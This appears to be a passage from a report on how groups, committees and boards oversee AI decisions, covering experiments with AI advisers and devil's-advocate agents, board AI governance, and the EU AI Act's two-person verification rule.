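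| Team | Chose the best candidate | Share of the members' separate facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 28% (7 of 25) | 39% |
| Three people and a chatbot with all the facts | 68% (19 of 28) | 79% |
| Two people and a chatbot with one member's share | 29% (8 of 28) | 58% |

Random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time, so the discussions without AI barely helped. Six of the seven successful human teams had a member who preferred the right candidate from the start.

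The third row is the most relevant to oversight, because the chatbot's facts were incomplete and it recommended a wrong candidate. Most teams rejected its advice, but they usually fell back on the candidate they had preferred before the discussion. That would be enough for an overseer who only has to block bad recommendations, but not for one who has to find the right answer. The teams in the second row did well largely by accepting the chatbot's recommendation, so their results are less reassuring than they look. Zercher and colleagues did not test an AI that has every fact and still draws the wrong conclusion. They also had no one do the task alone, so the experiment can't show whether teams do better than individuals.

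Getting group members to share more information doesn't always improve their decision. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, while others had a one-off reminder to share information, a human facilitator or an AI facilitator. The AI facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing out the least active members. Neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

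A newer experiment was more encouraging. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose between candidates for a university post. An AI facilitator that did not know the candidates' attributes summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The share of groups that chose correctly rose from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent, and was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

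Part of this gain may have come from helping people agree. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Groups that received private messages revealed hardly more of the six separately held facts about the best candidate than groups without help (1.9 against 1.7). Yet they did as well as groups with a shared facilitator, which revealed 2.3. The two experiments also used different AI models, tasks and group sizes, so it is unclear why decisions improved in only one.

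Both suggest that groups need help to pool what they know, and that an organisation should check that the help changes decisions as well as conversations. A simple method for a launch meeting would be to have everyone write down the faults they know of before anyone says whether to launch, then share the full list with the group. None of these experiments tested a plain list without an AI.

### Groups that see an AI's advice

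In many oversight tasks, such as checking a score against an application, everyone sees the same evidence. Discussion then can't reveal facts that only some members know, so its main benefit would be better reasoning.

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people who decided alone with 92 groups of two or three that had to reach a consensus in a chat room. The 326 online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several American states have used.

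| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy for white defendants minus accuracy for Black defendants | 14.0 points | 1.8 points |

The groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and the small difference in overall accuracy could easily be chance. On average, individuals rejected 47 per cent of the AI's wrong advice and 37 per cent of its correct advice, while groups rejected 32 and 24 per cent. These averages give a d', the signal detection measure of how well people tell wrong advice from correct advice, of about 0.26 for individuals and 0.24 for groups. Discussion seems to have made people less willing to contradict the AI without making them better at recognising when it was wrong.

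The chat logs suggest how this happened. Some groups opened with the AI's prediction, and others used it to end an argument. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". A recruiter and a manager who disagree about a candidate could easily use a hiring score in the same way. They would then record a joint human decision, even though the AI had in effect made it.

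Individuals were much less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, but this gap nearly disappeared when people discussed cases in groups. Groups were no better than individuals on two other main measures of fairness, including whether they gave the same treatment to two defendants who differed only in race.

In their experiment, Chiang and colleagues found little sign that groups shifted blame to the AI. Group members gave the AI more of the credit for correct decisions than individuals did, but about the same share of the blame for wrong ones, once the researchers had adjusted for the number of people involved.

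These participants were anonymous members of the public doing a hard task, and they saw the AI's prediction before forming their own view. Experienced colleagues might be less swayed by it. In 13 groups, members had opposing ideas about how race or the seriousness of the charge affects reoffending. Those groups agreed with the AI in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the other 79 groups, but were no more accurate. This is only weak evidence that differing views make groups more independent of the AI, because there were few such groups and the analysis was exploratory.

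### Appointing someone to disagree

A *devil's advocate* argues against the view that a group is settling on. In experiments on safety culture, this did little when everyone knew the dissent was an act. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that the role can also threaten a person's acceptance by the group, and explores giving it to an AI in groups where some members have more power than others. An AI has no career to protect, but its objections are no more sincere than those of a person assigned the role.

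Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, tried this in 120 groups, again with predictions about reoffending. Each person made their own prediction, then saw a purpose-built AI's advice and discussed the case. In some groups, a second AI challenged either the advice or the majority's opinion. This second AI either asked three critical questions at the start or replied throughout the conversation.

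Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that challenged the AI's advice throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.047). With four comparisons, the chance of at least one significant result by luck is up to 20 per cent. More importantly for oversight, no version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice.

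The researchers had created a blind spot in the advising AI by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offences from its training data. The AI was right in only 37.5 per cent of the test cases involving such defendants. The gain from the devil's advocate came mainly from other cases, so it did not reliably expose the fault that an overseer would most want to find. The devil's advocate had the AI's prediction but no information about the training data. A dissenter with that information might do better.

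Participants in the most accurate groups, which had a devil's advocate, felt the least successful and rated their teammates' contributions as less useful than participants in groups without one did. A manager who judged review meetings by how satisfied people were could therefore abandon an arrangement that worked.

Córdova and colleagues' facilitator also argued against early agreement, but it always combined this with summaries and prompts for quiet members to speak, so nobody can tell how much the dissent contributed. An organisation can instead get sincere dissent by recording each reviewer's opinion before the meeting and beginning with anyone who disagrees.

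### Whether the membership of a group changes its scrutiny

In the best-known experiment on this question, the psychologist Samuel Sommers had six-person mock juries consider the trial of a Black defendant (*On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, 2006). Some juries were all white, and others had four white and two Black members. The mixed juries discussed a wider range of information. White jurors cited more facts and made fewer errors on mixed juries, so the Black jurors' contributions do not fully explain the difference. White jurors on mixed juries were also more lenient towards the defendant before the discussion began, perhaps because they expected to have to defend their view to a more varied group.

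Because Sommers decided the make-up of the juries, the experiment is fairly good evidence that composition caused the difference. Factual errors are also a more objective outcome than people's opinions of their team. But the study had only about 30 juries and one trial, in which race was an obvious issue. A mixed panel might similarly take more care over a hiring system accused of discrimination, but there is less reason to expect the same effect to help a panel find a software bug.

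Evidence about boards comes from real decisions but shows less about cause. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,271 recalls of medical products by 92 American companies between 2002 and 2013. Companies with women on the board recalled products with the most serious defects 28 days sooner than those with all-male boards. They also made more than twice as many recalls for minor defects, where managers have more freedom to decide.

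The delay before a serious recall is a useful measure because patients may be harmed while a company hesitates. But companies choose their directors, and a cautious company might both appoint more women and recall products faster. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. The number of minor recalls is even harder to interpret. It has the same problem as Edmondson's hospital error counts, since a higher number could reflect more caution or more defects. A recall also begins only after someone has found a fault, so the study concerns how quickly companies act on known faults. It does not show that women directors notice more faults, or that adding a woman to an AI company's board would speed up its response.

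### AI committees and company boards

Few large American companies disclosed board-level oversight of AI when generative AI became widespread. *People, Skills and Culture for Effective AI Governance* (Carney and Davis, 2024) cites a study of annual filings by S&P 500 companies from September 2022 to September 2023. Thirteen per cent of the companies disclosed at least one director with AI expertise, 1.6 per cent disclosed that the board or one of its committees had specific responsibility for AI, and 0.8 per cent, or about four companies, disclosed an AI ethics board.

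The study counted directors as experts if they had worked for a company in AI "or a relevant industry", or had sat on its board, so a director could qualify without ever having tested a model. Such a director may still ask better questions than colleagues who know nothing about AI. Carney and Davis recommend that every director have a basic understanding of AI, and that boards without enough knowledge train their members, recruit new ones or set up an outside advisory committee.

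What companies disclose about AI risk is a poor substitute for evidence about incidents. If companies with an AI expert on the board disclose more, the expert may have made them more open, or they may use more AI, which gives them more to disclose and more reason to recruit an expert. Neither explanation implies fewer failures. Companies can also describe their own conduct too favourably. In an Australian survey that Carney and Davis report, 78 per cent of organisations said their use of AI was in line with responsible practices, but only 29 per cent said they had put such practices in place.

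Counting incidents would not show whether a change of board improved oversight either, since a better-informed board may uncover more of them. Researchers could instead use Wowak and colleagues' measure and record how long a company takes to act after the first report of a serious AI fault, before and after it changes its board. A shorter delay would be an improvement even if the number of reports rose.

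A committee's powers probably matter as much as its membership. At the Australian telecoms company Telstra, a committee reviews every high-impact AI system, including those bought from suppliers. Its members come from legal, data, cyber security, privacy, risk, digital inclusion and communications teams. It can endorse a proposed use, recommend changes or refer the decision to more senior staff. This arrangement brings together people who hold different facts, as a hidden-profile problem requires. However, the description of the committee does not include how many faults it has caught or how often managers accept its advice.

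An advisory board can warn of a danger in time and still fail to stop it. In 2022 the AI ethics board of Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, voted against a limited trial of Taser-armed drones for police. Weeks later, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine members of the board resigned, and the company paused the project. Members can resign only once, however, and a single case can't show how often companies go ahead against a board's advice.

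People may also sit on a committee without having any influence. Morgan and colleagues cite a report that data specialists in Britain's National Health Service were on administrative pay grades and had no part in high-level decisions. Adding one of them to a committee of consultants would give it the right knowledge, but the specialist might not feel able to contradict anyone. The European code addresses a related weakness at board level by separating those who monitor risk from those who run products.

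### The two-person check in the AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second reviewer for one kind of AI, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people from a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This rule applies from December 2027, like the other rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's annex.

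The evidence supports the word "separately". The 2023 experiment on reoffending allows a rough comparison. Suppose two people had judged each case alone, and the AI's advice took effect only if both agreed with it. Wrong advice would have taken effect in 28 per cent of cases if their mistakes were independent (0.53 × 0.53), and in 53 per cent if they always made the same mistakes. Both figures are below the 68 per cent for groups that discussed the cases.

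The rule would also have blocked correct advice. Individuals rejected 37 per cent of it, so a pair would have blocked between 37 and 60 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the groups. A second check is therefore most useful when acting on a false match does much more harm than missing a true one, such as when an innocent person could be arrested. It would be a bad rule for a system that warns of sepsis, because a patient could die before two doctors agreed.

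In practice, the two checkers are likely to make the same mistakes, because both look at the same blurred image and know that the AI has proposed a match. Each may also take less care because the other will check. The Act does not require the first person's answer to be hidden from the second, and its preamble allows one of the two to be the system's operator. An organisation could strengthen the check by hiding the first answer and occasionally inserting known false matches. It would then learn how many of these get past both people, and whether each person catches a smaller share when they know that someone else is checking.

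The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields could do some of the greatest harm.

### Which arrangement suits which task

Whether reviewers should work separately or discuss their judgements depends mainly on whether they have the same information. The evidence favours separate reviews when they do. Reviewers with different information have to exchange facts, which no voting rule can do for them.

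| Task | Arrangement the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs that all reviewers can see, such as scores or face matches | Record separate judgements first, then discuss only the disagreements | Moderate for keeping reviews separate, weaker for the discussion that follows |
| Approving a launch when different people know of different faults | Collect everyone's facts in writing, then discuss them before anyone states a preference | Strong that groups fail to share facts, moderate that help improves the decision |
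| Deciding whether a system treats people fairly | Have a varied group discuss it, after each member has recorded a view | Weak to moderate, mainly from mock juries |
| Stopping a system that may be causing serious harm | Let one competent person stop it, and have a group review the decision afterwards | Mostly argument, since these experiments did not test emergencies |
| Overseeing a company's AI as a whole | Give a board committee direct access to unresolved faults and the power to delay a release | Weak, because most of the evidence concerns disclosure or other industries |

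The advice to record a judgement first rests partly on inference. In the 2024 experiment, every group member made a prediction before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment did not test whether this step helps. But recording a judgement takes little effort, and it preserves doubts that discussion might otherwise suppress. For the most important outputs, reviewers should also give their judgement before they see the AI's answer, so that the answer does not influence them.

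An organisation can also use recorded judgements to check whether its meetings are worth the time. It can plant known faults and compare what reviewers flagged alone with what the group decided. If the group often drops correct objections, the organisation could require a written reason before anyone overrules an objection, and name the person who overruled it.
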